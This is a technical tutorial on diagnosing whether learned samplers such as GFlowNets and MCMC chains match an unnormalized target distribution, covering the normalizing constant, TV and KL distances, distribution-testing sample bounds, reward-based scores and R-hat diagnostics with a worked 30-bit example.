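# Diagnosing whether a learned sampler matches an unnormalized target distribution

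## The target, the sampler and what a test may use

A learned sampler is a model trained to generate random objects, such as molecules, strings of text, evolutionary trees, or values for the unknowns in a statistical model. Its designers want it to generate each object x with probability proportional to a non-negative score R(x), which they can calculate for any single object. In drug design, the score may estimate how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. In Bayesian statistics, it is the prior probability of a hypothesis multiplied by the likelihood of the data under that hypothesis. Sampling in proportion to the score, rather than searching for the single best object, produces a varied set of good candidates or, in the Bayesian case, the range of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data. Training rarely gets the probabilities exactly right, and the error is hard to measure because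 the correct probabilities are usually unavailable.

### Unnormalized targets and the constant Z

Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives the distribution that the sampler should match:

π(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of R(x′) over all objects x′.

Z is the normalizing constant, which physicists call the partition function and Bayesian statisticians call the marginal likelihood. When a tester can calculate R but not Z, π is an unnormalized target. The tester can still calculate the relative probability of any two objects exactly, because π(x)/π(y) = R(x)/R(y), but can't calculate their absolute probabilities. A score of 2 could correspond to a probability of 4% or of one in a trillion.

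On combinatorial spaces the sum has too many terms. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, assembled small molecules from building blocks, in a space of up to 10^16 states. A computer that scored a million of them per second would need about 300 years to add them up. Faster methods exist for some targets but not in general. The standard hard case is the Ising model, a set of magnetic spins that each point up or down, with a score that depends on which pairs agree. Computing its Z exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. *Ising Model Partition Function Computation as a Weighted Counting Problem* (2022) derives this from a general theory of weighted counting. *How to calculate partition functions using convex programming hierarchies* (2016) cites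 a 1993 result of Jerrum and Sinclair that even approximating Z within any polynomial factor is NP-hard for general interactions, but that an efficient randomized approximation exists if all the interactions favor agreement. So whether Z can be computed or approximated efficiently depends on the target, and *Pirogov–Sinai Theory Beyond Lattices* (2024) makes the same point about models on graphs more broadly. A neural network's score has no such structure to exploit.

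Without Z, a tester cannot compute π(x) to compare it with the sampler's probability q(x). Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026), in *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method*, observe that most standard distances between a sample and a target require integration under the target, which cannot be done when the target is intractable. Even with Z, the tester would have to compare the two probabilities for every object. Bengio and colleagues could do this on a four-dimensional grid with sides of length 8 because it has only 4,096 cells. They computed Z exactly and estimated the sampler's probabilities by counting visits to each cell. With 10^16 molecules, nearly every count would be zero. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) say that for most problems, nobody can compare sampler and target directly.

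### A worked example with two modes

One small target will serve for all the tests. The objects are strings of 30 bits, k is the number of ones in a string, and

R(x) = 2·0.1^k + 0.1^(30−k).

Here Z has a closed form. In the sum of 0.1^k over all strings, each bit independently contributes a factor of 1 if it is zero and 0.1 if it is one, so the sum is (1 + 0.1)^30 = 1.1^30, or about 17.45. The sum of 0.1^(30−k) is the same by symmetry, so Z = 2·1.1^30 + 1.1^30 = 3·1.1^30, or about 52.3.

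The first term of R gives more weight to strings with few ones. A string can be drawn with probability proportional to 0.1^k by setting each bit to one with probability 1/11, which gives 2.7 ones on average. The second term gives more weight to strings with few zeros, and the same method with probability 10/11 gives 27.3 ones on average. The target is therefore a mixture of these two distributions, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, and a correct sampler would draw from its two modes (regions of high probability) in those proportions. Very little probability lies between the modes. Strings with exactly 15 ones are the most numerous kind (155 million of the 1.07 billion strings), but their total probability is about 9 in a billion.

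A computer could enumerate all 2^30 strings in this example to find the right answer, but the tester must proceed as if that answer were unknown.

### How a GFlowNet generates an object

Much of the work on testing learned samplers for discrete objects concerns the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Bengio and colleagues introduced. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, starting from an initial state s₀, such as an empty graph. At each state s, it draws the next state s′ from a forward policy P_F(s′|s), usually a neural network. When it stops, the current state is the finished object. The sequence of states is called a trajectory, and its probability is the product of the forward probabilities along it.

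For bit strings one could write the bits from left to right. Each string then has exactly one trajectory, the possible states form a tree, and q(x) is a product of 30 factors. (Language models generate text in the same way.) But one could also start from thirty zeros and switch on bits in any order until a stop action. A string with k ones then has k! trajectories, and the string of thirty ones has 30!, about 2.7·10^32. Molecules resemble the second scheme, since a chemist or a program can attach the same blocks in many orders. The sampler's probability for an object becomes a sum:

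q(x) = the sum, over all trajectories that end in x, of the product of P_F(s_t|s_{t−1}).

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022) note in *Trajectory balance* that the number of such paths can grow exponentially with their length. For these samplers, a tester has to estimate q(x) even for a single object (the section on importance weights gives the estimator).

The many paths also make a naive training method sample from the wrong distribution. In this method, the policy treats the states as a tree and chooses each action in proportion to the total reward that lies beyond it. Bengio and colleagues proved that if n(x) action sequences lead to x, this policy samples x in proportion to n(x)R(x), not R(x). This makes large molecules exponentially too likely. In the scheme that switches on bits, the string of thirty ones gains a factor of 30! over the string of thirty zeros. Nearly all the probability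 moves to the second mode, and the first mode keeps about 4·10^−26 when it should have 2/3 of the probability.

A GFlowNet corrects for this with a backward policy P_B(s|s′), a probability for each way in which state s′ could have arisen. Followed from x back to s₀, it splits the reward of x among the trajectories that lead there. The trajectory balance condition of Whitammer and colleagues demands, for every complete trajectory,

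Z · (product of P_F(s_t|s_{t−1})) = R(x) · (product of P_B(s_{t−1}|s_t)).

Summing both sides over all trajectories that end in x gives Z·q(x) on the left and R(x) on the right, because every path back from x ends at s₀ and the backward probabilities therefore sum to one. So q(x) = R(x)/Z, however many paths lead to x. In training, Z is a learned parameter, and the loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) points out that the rewards and the backward policy together determine the right distribution over trajectories. Sampling from that distribution directly would require starting from finished objects that already follow the target, which aren't available, so training has to find a forward policy that produces the same distribution starting from s₀.

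### Measuring the error: two faulty samplers

Two distances recur in what follows. The total variation distance is

TV(q, π) = half the sum of |q(x) − π(x)| over all objects.

Total variation (TV) distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no objects. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that q and π assign to the same set of objects, so if TV is 0.05, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most five percentage points. Canonne (2022), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, gives several reasons to prefer it. It is a metric, processing the data afterwards cannot increase it, and it measures how well anyone could tell the two sources apart. For any rule that guesses the source of a single draw, the rates of the two kinds of mistake add up to at least 1 − TV.

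The KL divergence is an average log ratio, and it has two directions:

KL(q||π) = the average of log(q(x)/π(x)) over draws from the sampler,

KL(π||q) = the average of log(π(x)/q(x)) over draws from the target.

Both KL divergences are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Each is zero only when the sampler matches the target exactly, and neither has an upper limit. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance (TV) is at most the square root of half of either KL divergence.

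Samplers B and C have both learned the worked example badly. Sampler B covers both modes but gives them equal weight. It tosses a fair coin to choose between probabilities 1/11 and 10/11, then sets each bit to one with the chosen probability. Sampler C misses the second mode and always uses probability 1/11, so it produces 15 or more ones about once in a hundred million draws.

| | TV | KL averaged over the sampler's draws | KL averaged over the target's draws |
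|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler B | 1/6 | 0.059 nats | 0.057 nats |
| Sampler C | 1/3 | 0.41 nats | 18.2 nats |

The TV distance is the probability moved from one mode to the other, which is a sixth for B and a third for C. The modes overlap so little that the corrections are of order 10^−8. For C, KL(q||π) is the average of log(q/π) over strings in the first mode, where q is 3/2 times π, so it equals log(3/2), or 0.41. KL(π||q) also averages over the second mode, which holds a third of the target's probability and which C almost never samples. There log(π/q) averages about 55 nats, and a third of that, less 0.27 from the first mode, gives 18.2. This value is finite only because C gives every string nonzero probability. A sampler that could never produce the second mode would have infinite KL(π||q), but its KL(q||π) would still be 0.41.

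If a sampler drops part of the target but reproduces the rest perfectly, KL(q||π) is log(1/m), where m is the mass of the part it keeps. Missing a mode with 1% of the mass therefore adds only about 0.01 nats. *Beyond ELBOs* (2024), a large comparison of sampling methods, describes KL(q||π) as mode-seeking and scores based on it as insensitive to mode collapse. It recommends scores based on KL(π||q) for detecting collapse. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) shows this problem in peptides, where training on KL(q||π) often misses some high-energy backbone conformations that matter for the true distribution.

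KL(q||π) heavily penalizes the opposite fault, producing objects that have almost no probability under the target. Suppose a sampler is correct 95% of the time and otherwise returns a random string with exactly 15 ones. Its TV is 0.05 and its KL(π||q) is also about 0.05, but its KL(q||π) is 0.73 nats, higher than sampler C's.

Could the training loss stand in for these distances? Under a condition, yes. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved that

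KL(q||π) + KL(π||q) ≤ c·√(2·A·L),

where L is half the squared log ratio, averaged over the training trajectories, and c is at most 2 for trajectory balance. A measures coverage. To find it, take each trajectory's share of the disagreement between the sampler and the target, divide by how often training visits that trajectory, and keep the largest value. If A is moderate, a small loss does mean a small error.

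Sampler C shows what happens otherwise. Suppose it writes its bits from left to right and trains on its own draws, with the learned constant at 2·1.1^30, about 34.9, where the true Z is 52.3. The two sides of the balance condition agree on almost every trajectory it draws, and L is about 10^−8. But training almost never visits the strings where C is wrong, so A is about 5·10^29 and the bound allows an error of tens of billions of nats. The trainer can't look up A, because it depends on the disagreement, which is unknown. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that the sampler matches the target unless something else shows that training covered all the strings it needed to.

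### What a tester may have

Testing a sampler with the distances defined above requires data. The available data vary greatly between samplers and determine which tests are possible.

A tester can always draw samples from the sampler, usually with little compute. The tester can also evaluate R(x) for any object, whether or not the sampler produced it, although a score that requires a laboratory measurement is harder to obtain. Bengio and colleagues used a neural network's prediction of binding strength as the reward. A test of such a sampler checks it against the prediction, so even a perfect result would not show whether the molecules bind.

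Testing a sampler from its draws alone becomes impractical on large spaces. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023) cites the known result that, given only samples from two distributions over n-bit strings, a tester needs on the order of 2^(2n/3) samples to tell whether the distributions are equal or far apart. Up to constants, that is about a million samples for 30 bits and about 10^20 for 100 bits. Researchers in distribution testing, the branch of computer science that studies such problems, have therefore studied stronger kinds of access. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, analyzed "dual" access, where the tester can both draw samples and query the exact probability of any object. A learned sampler offers this access if only one path leads to each object, because q(x) is then a product of known factors. If many paths lead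 to the same object, the tester can at best estimate q(x).

Dual access is powerful, and it shows precisely where the missing constant hurts. The method that Canonne (2020), in *A Survey on Distribution Testing*, describes for estimating TV rests on an identity:

TV(q, π) = the average over draws from q of max(0, 1 − π(x)/q(x)).

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a few hundred draws can distinguish an error below 0.1 from an error above 0.2, whatever the size of the space. For sampler C, π/q is 2/3 on essentially every draw, so a single draw is enough to get the correct error of 1/3. For B, the term is 0 for draws from the first mode and 1/3 for draws from the second, which averages to 1/6. Even when the sampler's probabilities are known, the test needs an accurate Z, because π(x) is R(x)/Z. If we use the value of Z that C learned in training, 34.9, the term is 0 for every draw from C, which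 is a perfect score.

Exact draws from the target would settle much of this, since they reach the modes that the sampler has lost. They are also the rarest resource, because anyone who could produce them at will would hardly need a learned sampler. They exist for artificial targets like the worked example, and for some problems in which the tester can simulate data from known parameters. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) lists which of its evaluation scores need exact draws. These include the score based on KL(π||q), the direction of KL that exposes a lost mode, and two general-purpose distances between samples.

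The last kind of access is the conditional query. The tester names a set S of objects, and the sampler draws from its distribution restricted to S, returning each x in S with probability q(x)/q(S). Few samplers can do this for an arbitrary set. Canonne also covers restricted versions that allow only pairs of objects or only intervals of an ordered space. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (2025) uses the interval version to estimate TV for samplers over the integers.

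### Perfect fit, size of error, and ranking

People who ask whether a sampler "works" may mean different things, and a tool that is useful for one question can be useless for another.

A user may want to know whether the sampler fits the target perfectly. In the standard definition from Canonne's survey, a test must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the two distributions are equal, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if their TV distance exceeds a threshold ε. If they differ but their TV distance is at most ε, either answer is valid. Testing a trained network for equality is slightly odd, because no one expects a perfect fit and a sensitive test with enough data will reject any learned sampler. A rejection is still informative if it takes few samples or shows where the sampler is wrong. Refuting a perfect fit doesn't require Z, because a correct sampler has the same ratio R(x)/q(x)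 for every object, so finding two objects with different ratios is enough.

More often the size of the error matters, because a sampler that is 1% off is good enough for most purposes but one that is 33% off is not. Two formal tasks address this: a tolerant test, which must accept when the error is below one threshold and reject when it is above a higher one, and a distance estimate, which returns TV to within ±ε. With samples alone, tolerant testing typically requires far more samples than testing for equality, according to Canonne's later survey. An unnormalized target adds a further difficulty, because the size of the error usually involves Z.

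Developers who compare training methods only need to know which of two samplers is better, and here the constant can drop out. Since π(x) = R(x)/Z,

KL(q||π) = (the average of log(q(x)/R(x)) over draws from the sampler) + log Z,

and log Z is the same for every sampler of the same target. The average is −3.90 for B and −3.55 for C, so B is better by 0.35 nats, and the tester learns this without any idea of what Z is. Whether B is good or merely less bad remains unknown until someone supplies log Z = 3.96. The ranking also takes on the preferences of the distance behind it. The sampler with 5% of junk strings scores −3.23, which places it below C, although C has lost a third of the target and by TV its error is more than six times as large.

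## Samples and their rewards: what counting and averaging show

The most direct test of a sampler is to compare how often it produces each object with that object's target probability. This test fails on a large space because nearly every count is zero. GFlowNet researchers therefore either choose a space small enough to enumerate or look only at the rewards of the samples.

### How many samples a test needs

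In the simplest target, all N objects have the same score, so a correct sampler is uniform. Suppose a faulty sampler draws uniformly from only a random half of the objects. Its TV from the target is 1/2, but the tester doesn't know which half it uses. As long as every draw is new, both samplers produce a list of distinct random objects, and no analysis can tell the lists apart. The tester has to rely on repeats, which the faulty sampler produces twice as often. A sample of m draws contains about m²/2 pairs, and under the uniform distribution each pair matches with probability 1/N. Repeats therefore start to appear when m reaches about √N, for the same reason that a shared birthday is more likely than not among 23 people.

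Detecting smaller errors takes more draws. The probability that two draws match is the sum of q(x)², which is 1/N for a uniform sampler and at least (1 + 4ε²)/N for one whose TV from uniform is ε. The collision test counts matching pairs among m draws and rejects the sampler if there are too many. A uniform sampler produces about m²/(2N) matching pairs, with a standard deviation of about the square root of that number. An error of ε raises the expected count by a fraction of at least 4ε², which becomes detectable once m is of order √N/ε². Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, proved that the test works with this many samples. Earlier analyses had only shown that √N/ε⁴ were enough. Paninski's lower bound implies that no test can improve on √N/ε² by more than a constant factor.

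A tolerant test that accepts errors below ε₁ and rejects those above ε₂ costs far more. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, found the number of samples up to a logarithmic factor:

√N/ε₂² + (N/log N) · max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁/ε₂².

The first term is the number of samples needed to test for equality. The second is nearly linear in N and soon exceeds the first as the tolerated error grows. With only as many samples as an equality test needs, a tester can tolerate an error of only about 1/√N, which is 0.00003 for the 30-bit strings of the worked example. The table gives orders of magnitude, without constants, for the number of samples needed to reject a TV of 0.1.

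| | N = 2^30 | N = 2^70 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only a perfect sampler | 3.3 million | 3.4·10^12 |
| Accept any error up to 0.05 | 1.3 billion | 6·10^20 |

If the sampler draws a thousand objects per second, the equality test on a space of 2^70 objects would take about 109 years, and the tolerant test about 19 billion years. These bounds don't apply to tests that use conditional queries, as a later section explains.

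Uniform targets are a hard case, and Canonne and colleagues also show how the number of samples needed depends on the target's shape. They replace √N in the equality test with a quantity that is at most (the sum of π(x)^(2/3))^(3/2). This bound equals √N for a uniform target, or 32,768 for 30-bit strings. It is about 520 for the worked example, where a few strings hold much of the probability. But the result assumes that the tester has an explicit description of π, which an unnormalized target doesn't provide.

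The bounds also assume that the tester doesn't know where the fault is. Someone who suspected sampler B's fault could detect it with a hundred draws. About 50 would come from the second mode, compared with about 33 from a correct sampler. The tester would again need to know the correct figure, which is calculated from Z.

*Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) evaluates seven programs that are meant to draw every solution of a logical formula with equal probability. The classical chi-squared test compares the count of each solution with its expected value, and it needs an average of at least five draws per solution. It could be run on between 3 and 46 of the 195 formulas, depending on the sampler. The paper's birthday test, which compares the number of repeated pairs with its known distribution, could be run on between 58 and 150, but it passed a sampler called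 Smarch that the other four tests rejected. Six of the seven samplers failed at least one test, and all six were rejected by a test that only checked how often each variable was true. A simple summary can be very effective if it is sensitive to the fault and the tester knows its correct value.

### Enumerating a small space

If a space has only thousands or millions of objects, a computer can score them all, add up the rewards to get Z, and calculate any property of the target. The standard artificial example is the hypergrid of Bengio and colleagues, which has high rewards near its corners and very low rewards between them. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* uses a four-dimensional hypergrid with sides of length 20, which has 160,000 cells. It measures error as the total variation distance (TV) between the target and the empirical distribution of the last 200,000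 training samples.

Even here, a perfect sampler would not score zero, because a finite sample never matches the target exactly. *gfnx* (2025), which presents a software library for GFlowNets, uses the same measure and includes this warning. If the target were uniform over 160,000 cells, a perfect sampler would score about 0.36 after 200,000 draws. Hypergrid targets are more concentrated, which lowers a perfect sampler's score, but a learned sampler's score still means little unless it is compared with what perfect samples would get.

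Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, brought enumeration to biochemical problems. Two of their tasks use DNA strings, with laboratory measurements of how strongly each string binds to a protein: 65,536 strings of length 8 for the protein SIX6 and 1,048,576 of length 10 for PHO4. Two others use small molecules scored by trained predictors, with 58,765 molecules in the set called QM9 and 34 million in the set called sEH. (A fifth, artificial task has multisets of 13 letters. The stated size of about 100 billion appears to count ordered sequences, since only 27,132 such multisets exist.)

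They did not calculate q(x), which would have meant adding up many trajectories for each object. They compared the rewards of the sampler's draws with the rewards that a correct sampler would produce. Enumeration gives the whole distribution of rewards under the target, including its mean:

target mean reward = the sum of π(x)R(x) = (the sum of R(x)²)/Z.

They compared whole distributions using the Anderson–Darling statistic, a standard measure of the gap between a sample and a known distribution that gives extra weight to the tails. It closely tracked the error in the mean (median R² 0.87), so they mostly reported the mean, estimated from 6,400 draws.

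GFlowNets trained with trajectory balance eventually reached the target mean on QM9, sEH and the artificial task, but stopped at 98.0% of it on SIX6 and 78.3% on PHO4. In the SIX6 runs, training had drawn 800,000 strings, about twelve times the 65,536 in the whole space. Shen and colleagues conclude that the main practical difficulty is keeping a GFlowNet from giving low-reward objects too much probability. An untrained network picks its actions almost at random, so it mostly produces low-reward objects at first. Developers often make the problem harder by raising the reward to a power between 3 and 10, which favors the best candidates but moves the target further from where training starts. Some of the researchers' changes to training helped a great deal, including extra training on high-reward objects, but none got past 80.2% of the target mean on PHO4.

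Bengio and colleagues had seen a sign of the same fault in their molecule experiment. They plotted the logarithm of each molecule's predicted unnormalized probability against the logarithm of its reward. The slope should have been 1 but was 0.58. At that slope, a molecule with ten times the reward of another gets only about four times the probability.

A rank correlation would not have detected this. Several GFlowNet studies had reported the Spearman correlation between log q(x) and the reward, which is 1.0 whenever the sampler's probabilities rank the objects in the same order as their rewards. A sampler with probabilities proportional to the square root of the reward would therefore get a perfect score despite having the wrong distribution.

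### Reducing samples to rewards

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search GFlowNets*, turned the comparison of means into an accuracy score:

accuracy = 100 · min(mean reward of the sampler / target mean reward, 1).

In the worked example, the target mean is 0.129. Sampler B's mean is 0.116, so its accuracy is 90%. Sampler C draws only from the first mode, where the rewards are higher, and its mean is 0.154. That is 120% of the target mean, which the cap lowers to 100%. The score therefore ranks C above B, although C's TV is twice as large.

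Without the cap, C's 120% would at least look suspicious. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* reports the relative error in either direction, which gives 20% for C and 10% for B. But two faults can cancel and leave no error. If C sets each bit to one with probability 0.0971 instead of 1/11 (about 0.0909), it makes slightly worse strings within the first mode, and its mean reward falls to the target value even though it still misses the second mode.

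| | TV | Mean reward / target mean | Accuracy with cap | Modes found | Mean reward of the 10 best distinct strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sampler | 0 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 0.46 |
| Sampler B | 1/6 | 90% | 90% | 2 | 0.46 |
| Sampler C | 1/3 | 120% | 100% | 1 | 0.38 |
| C with bit probability 0.0971 | 1/3 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.38 |

(The last two columns assume several thousand draws.)

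The mean reward also depends on very few objects. The target already gives high-reward strings more probability, and averaging the reward weights them by reward again. In the worked example, the string of thirty zeros and the string of thirty ones together hold 5.7% of the probability but contribute 74% of the mean reward. A sampler could give most of the other billion strings the wrong probabilities without changing its mean reward much.

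A wrong mean reward proves that the sampler is wrong. The gap between the sampler's mean reward and the target's can't exceed TV times the range of the rewards, so the gap divided by the range is a lower limit on TV. This limit is usually weak. For B it is 0.6%, when the true error is 16.7%. The 78.3% on PHO4 is good evidence of a fault, but it doesn't mean that 21.7% of the probability is in the wrong place. A correct mean doesn't show that the sampler is correct because, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, a sampler can match the target mean while q(x) is wrong for every x.

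Comparing the whole distribution of rewards is stricter. In the worked example it recovers the full error of both samplers, because strings near the first mode have rewards of 2, 0.2, 0.02, ..., while those near the second have rewards of 1, 0.1, 0.01, .... Rewards from the second series should make up a third of sampler C's draws, but C never produces them. This works only because the two modes happen to have different heights. If their heights were equal, with R(x) = 0.1^k + 0.1^(30−k), C would miss half of the target and its rewards would still have almost exactly the right distribution. No summary of the rewards alone could then reveal the fault, whatever the sample size.

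On spaces too large to enumerate, the target mean is usually unknown, and a higher mean reward doesn't show that a sampler is better, since a model that has collapsed onto the best mode also gets a high average. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* criticizes an earlier study for treating a higher mean as better. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) gives an example in which the target has four modes of equal weight. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model to maximize reward, achieved a mean reward of 6.96, and a GFlowNet achieved 3.44. But GRPO had put all its samples in one mode. The TV between its mode weights and the correct ones was 0.75, the worst possible value for this target, while the GFlowNet's was 0.104.

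Mode counts can detect this kind of collapse without Z or the target mean. They do need a definition of a mode, and Kim and colleagues say that choosing one "is not a trivial problem". For molecules, a common rule counts a molecule as a new mode if its reward is above a threshold and it is not too similar to any mode already on the list. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at a Tanimoto similarity of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures shared structural features. For sequences, Kim and colleagues also tried counting local optima, meaning strings that no small change improves. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) counts distinct objects with rewards in the top 0.5%, or the top 0.01% for the largest set. That rule doesn't test similarity, so it could count thousands of "modes" for sampler C, which visits only one.

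Whatever the definition, a mode counts in full after one visit. Suppose a sampler sends one draw in a thousand to the second mode when it should send one in three. Within 100,000 draws, it would almost certainly find the string of thirty ones and score two out of two. If nobody knows how many modes exist, C's count of one doesn't show that C missed a mode.

Top-k reward, the average reward of the k best distinct objects, has the same limits. In the worked example, the highest possible value for k = 10 is 0.46, and a sampler that produced only the ten highest-reward strings would reach it.

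These scores can rank the same methods differently. Kim and colleagues tested a method that partly dismantles finished objects, rebuilds them and trains the GFlowNet on the results. On sEH, adding it to trajectory balance left accuracy at 100% but raised the number of modes from 706 to 5,228. On the length-8 DNA strings, it raised accuracy from 85.6% to 97.1%, while the number of modes went from 320 to 316. Because accuracy is capped at 100%, a sampler that favors high rewards too strongly could also score 100% on sEH.

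### When the aim is discovery

These summaries can be useful because many users don't need exact proportions. When the reward is only a prediction, as in the molecule experiment of Bengio and colleagues, the user wants a batch of promising candidates that differ from one another, so that some are still good if the prediction is wrong about one family of molecules. Their best run found 2,339 distinct molecules with a predicted score above 8. The predictor's training data had only 233 such molecules, 39 of which the run also found. The thousand best molecules were also less alike than those from a reinforcement-learning method, with a mean similarity of 0.44 against 0.62.

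They also simulated a discovery campaign, in which the model proposed 200 molecules per round, a docking program scored them and the predictor learned from the results. After 1,800 docking evaluations, the ten best molecules averaged 8.83 for the GFlowNet and 8.27 for a Markov chain method called MARS. The result of the campaign is a better measure than TV for this purpose. Sampler B would do about as well as a correct sampler because it finds both modes easily. Sampler C would be a poor choice.

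In Bayesian statistics, the proportion of samples in each mode is used to estimate that mode's probability. If the two modes were rival explanations of some data, B's samples would give even odds when the correct odds are two to one, and finding both modes would not correct that error.

Many published counts also include every object seen during training. They measure how well the training procedure searched, and the finished sampler may behave differently. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* found that techniques which steer training towards high-reward objects help to discover modes but may make the learned distribution less accurate. So a high count is good evidence for a search method and poor evidence for the claim that a model samples in proportion to reward. (The section on comparing small sets of objects describes an experiment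 in which incorrect GFlowNets score perfectly on summaries of this kind.)

### From small spaces to large ones

A method that works on an enumerable space may not work on a large one, where nearly all of the probability belongs to objects that never appeared in training. On a small space, the sampler may encounter every object many times, as it did with SIX6, so it hardly has to generalize.

Whether a sampler reaches the target mean doesn't depend only on the size of the space. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, trajectory balance reached it on the 34 million molecules of sEH after drawing at most about 2% of them, but failed to on PHO4, which is over thirty times smaller. One plausible reason is that a trained predictor supplied the sEH rewards, which may be easier for a second network to learn than laboratory measurements. Tests on enumerable spaces are better evidence about large spaces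 when training samples only a small part of the space, as with sEH, than when it covers all of it.

Some large targets have enough structure that a tester can calculate correct values without enumerating every object. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* uses permutations of n items, with a reward of exp(f/2), where f is the number of items left in their original place. There are 40,320 permutations for n = 8 and about 2.4·10^18 for n = 20. The paper compares training losses that use the flows (the unnormalized probabilities passing through each state) with losses that use their logarithms. One loss based on the raw flows did fairly well on 8 items, with a relative error of 4.6% in the mean reward, but its error was 34.3% on 20 items.

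A sampler that had learned nothing and drew permutations uniformly would have an error of 34.3% in the mean, which matches that second figure. Its ℓ1 error in the distribution of f would be about 0.45, which also matches the reported result. The error in the learned log Z was 42.98, which is the true value of log Z, so the learned value was still close to zero. The method had therefore learned essentially nothing about the reward on the large space, although it had looked adequate on the small one.

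The losses based on logarithms, with a light penalty on total flow, did much better. Their errors in the mean reward were 0.1% and 0.2% on 8 items, and 3.5% and 2.5% on 20. The mean reward is only a summary, however. A sampler that memorized one permutation for each possible value of f, and drew them in the right proportions, would match both the mean reward and the distribution of f while producing only 20 of the 2.4·10^18 permutations.

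## Agreement between runs: Markov chain convergence diagnostics

Statisticians had to work without Z long before learned samplers existed. Their usual check needs neither Z nor the target mean: they run the same method several times from different starting points and see whether the results agree. The method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of objects. Warne, Baker and Simpson (2020), in *A practical guide to pseudo-marginal methods for computational inference in systems biology*, set out its best-known form, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. From the current object x, the algorithm draws a candidate x′ from a proposal distribution p(x′|x) and moves there with probability

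min(1, R(x′)p(x|x′) / (R(x)p(x′|x))).

Otherwise it stays at x for another step. Z cancels in the ratio. Under mild conditions, the distribution of the chain's position approaches π as the number of steps grows, but for most targets nobody knows how many steps are enough.

In the worked example, the simplest proposal flips one random bit. A chain started from a random string soon reaches one of the two modes, each with a probability of about a half. Moving to the other mode then takes about 400 million steps on average, because the chain must pass through strings with about 15 ones, which have tiny scores. Convergence diagnostics are meant to detect this kind of failure.

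### R-hat and the effective sample size

The most widely used diagnostic is R-hat. It needs a number for each object, such as the count of ones in a string. For M chains of N draws each, let W be the average variance within a chain and D the variance of the M chain means. These give a second estimate of the target's variance,

V = W·(N − 1)/N + D.

While the chains are still short, W tends to be too small, because no chain has covered the whole target. V tends to be too large, provided that the starting points were more spread out than the target. Both approach the true variance in the long run, so

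R-hat = √(V/W)

falls towards 1. If every chain draws independently from one distribution, the chain means differ only by chance, D is about W/N, and V is about equal to W. In current practice, each chain counts as two, its first half and its second half, so that a steady drift also shows up as a difference in means.

Suppose four bit-flipping chains split evenly between the two modes. The average count of ones is 2.7 in two chains and 27.3 in the other two, W is about 2.5, D is about 172, and R-hat is 8.4. But about one time in eight, four randomly started chains all end in the same mode, and R-hat is then close to 1.

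The second standard statistic is the effective sample size (ESS), here in its Markov chain version. (The version based on importance weights belongs to a later section.) Successive positions of a chain resemble each other, so n draws determine an average less precisely than n independent draws would. If ρ_t is the correlation between positions t steps apart,

ESS = n / (1 + 2·(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ...)).

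With ρ_t = 0.9^t, the correlations add up to 9, and 1,000 draws are worth only 53 independent ones. An ESS computed from one chain can be far too high, because a chain stuck in one mode may still mix well within it. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) therefore combines the correlations within chains with the variance between them. If the chains are stuck in different modes, the combined ESS drops to roughly the number of modes they found.

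### The 2019 repair

Gelman and Rubin proposed R-hat in 1992, and users commonly accepted values below 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues showed that this version misses two serious faults. In the first example, they ran four chains of 1,000 draws and gave one a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to reach the tails. R-hat was well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions because the means still agreed. In the second, the target was a Cauchy distribution and one chain was two units away from the rest, but the distribution's infinite variance made the variance within the chains so large that it hid the shift.

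Their repair has two parts. Rank-normalization replaces each value by its rank r among all S draws from all chains, and then by the normal score

z = Φ⁻¹((r − 3/8)/(S − 1/4)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The scores have a finite variance whatever the target. Folding replaces each value by its distance from the overall median before ranking, which turns a difference in spread into a difference in means. The new R-hat is the larger of the two results.

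Vehtari and colleagues also recommend a limit of 1.01 and at least four chains. Simulations with normal distributions gave the smallest faults that each limit catches:

| Fault | Limit of 1.1 | Limit of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All chains drift together | drift makes up 30% of the variance | 2% of the variance |
| One chain has a different mean | off by 1 standard deviation | off by 1/3 |
| One chain has a smaller spread | less than 1/4 of the others' standard deviation | less than 3/4 |

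The effective sample size (ESS) should exceed 400, based on needing about 50 effective draws in each of the eight half-chains. With fewer, the estimates of variance and correlation are unreliable.

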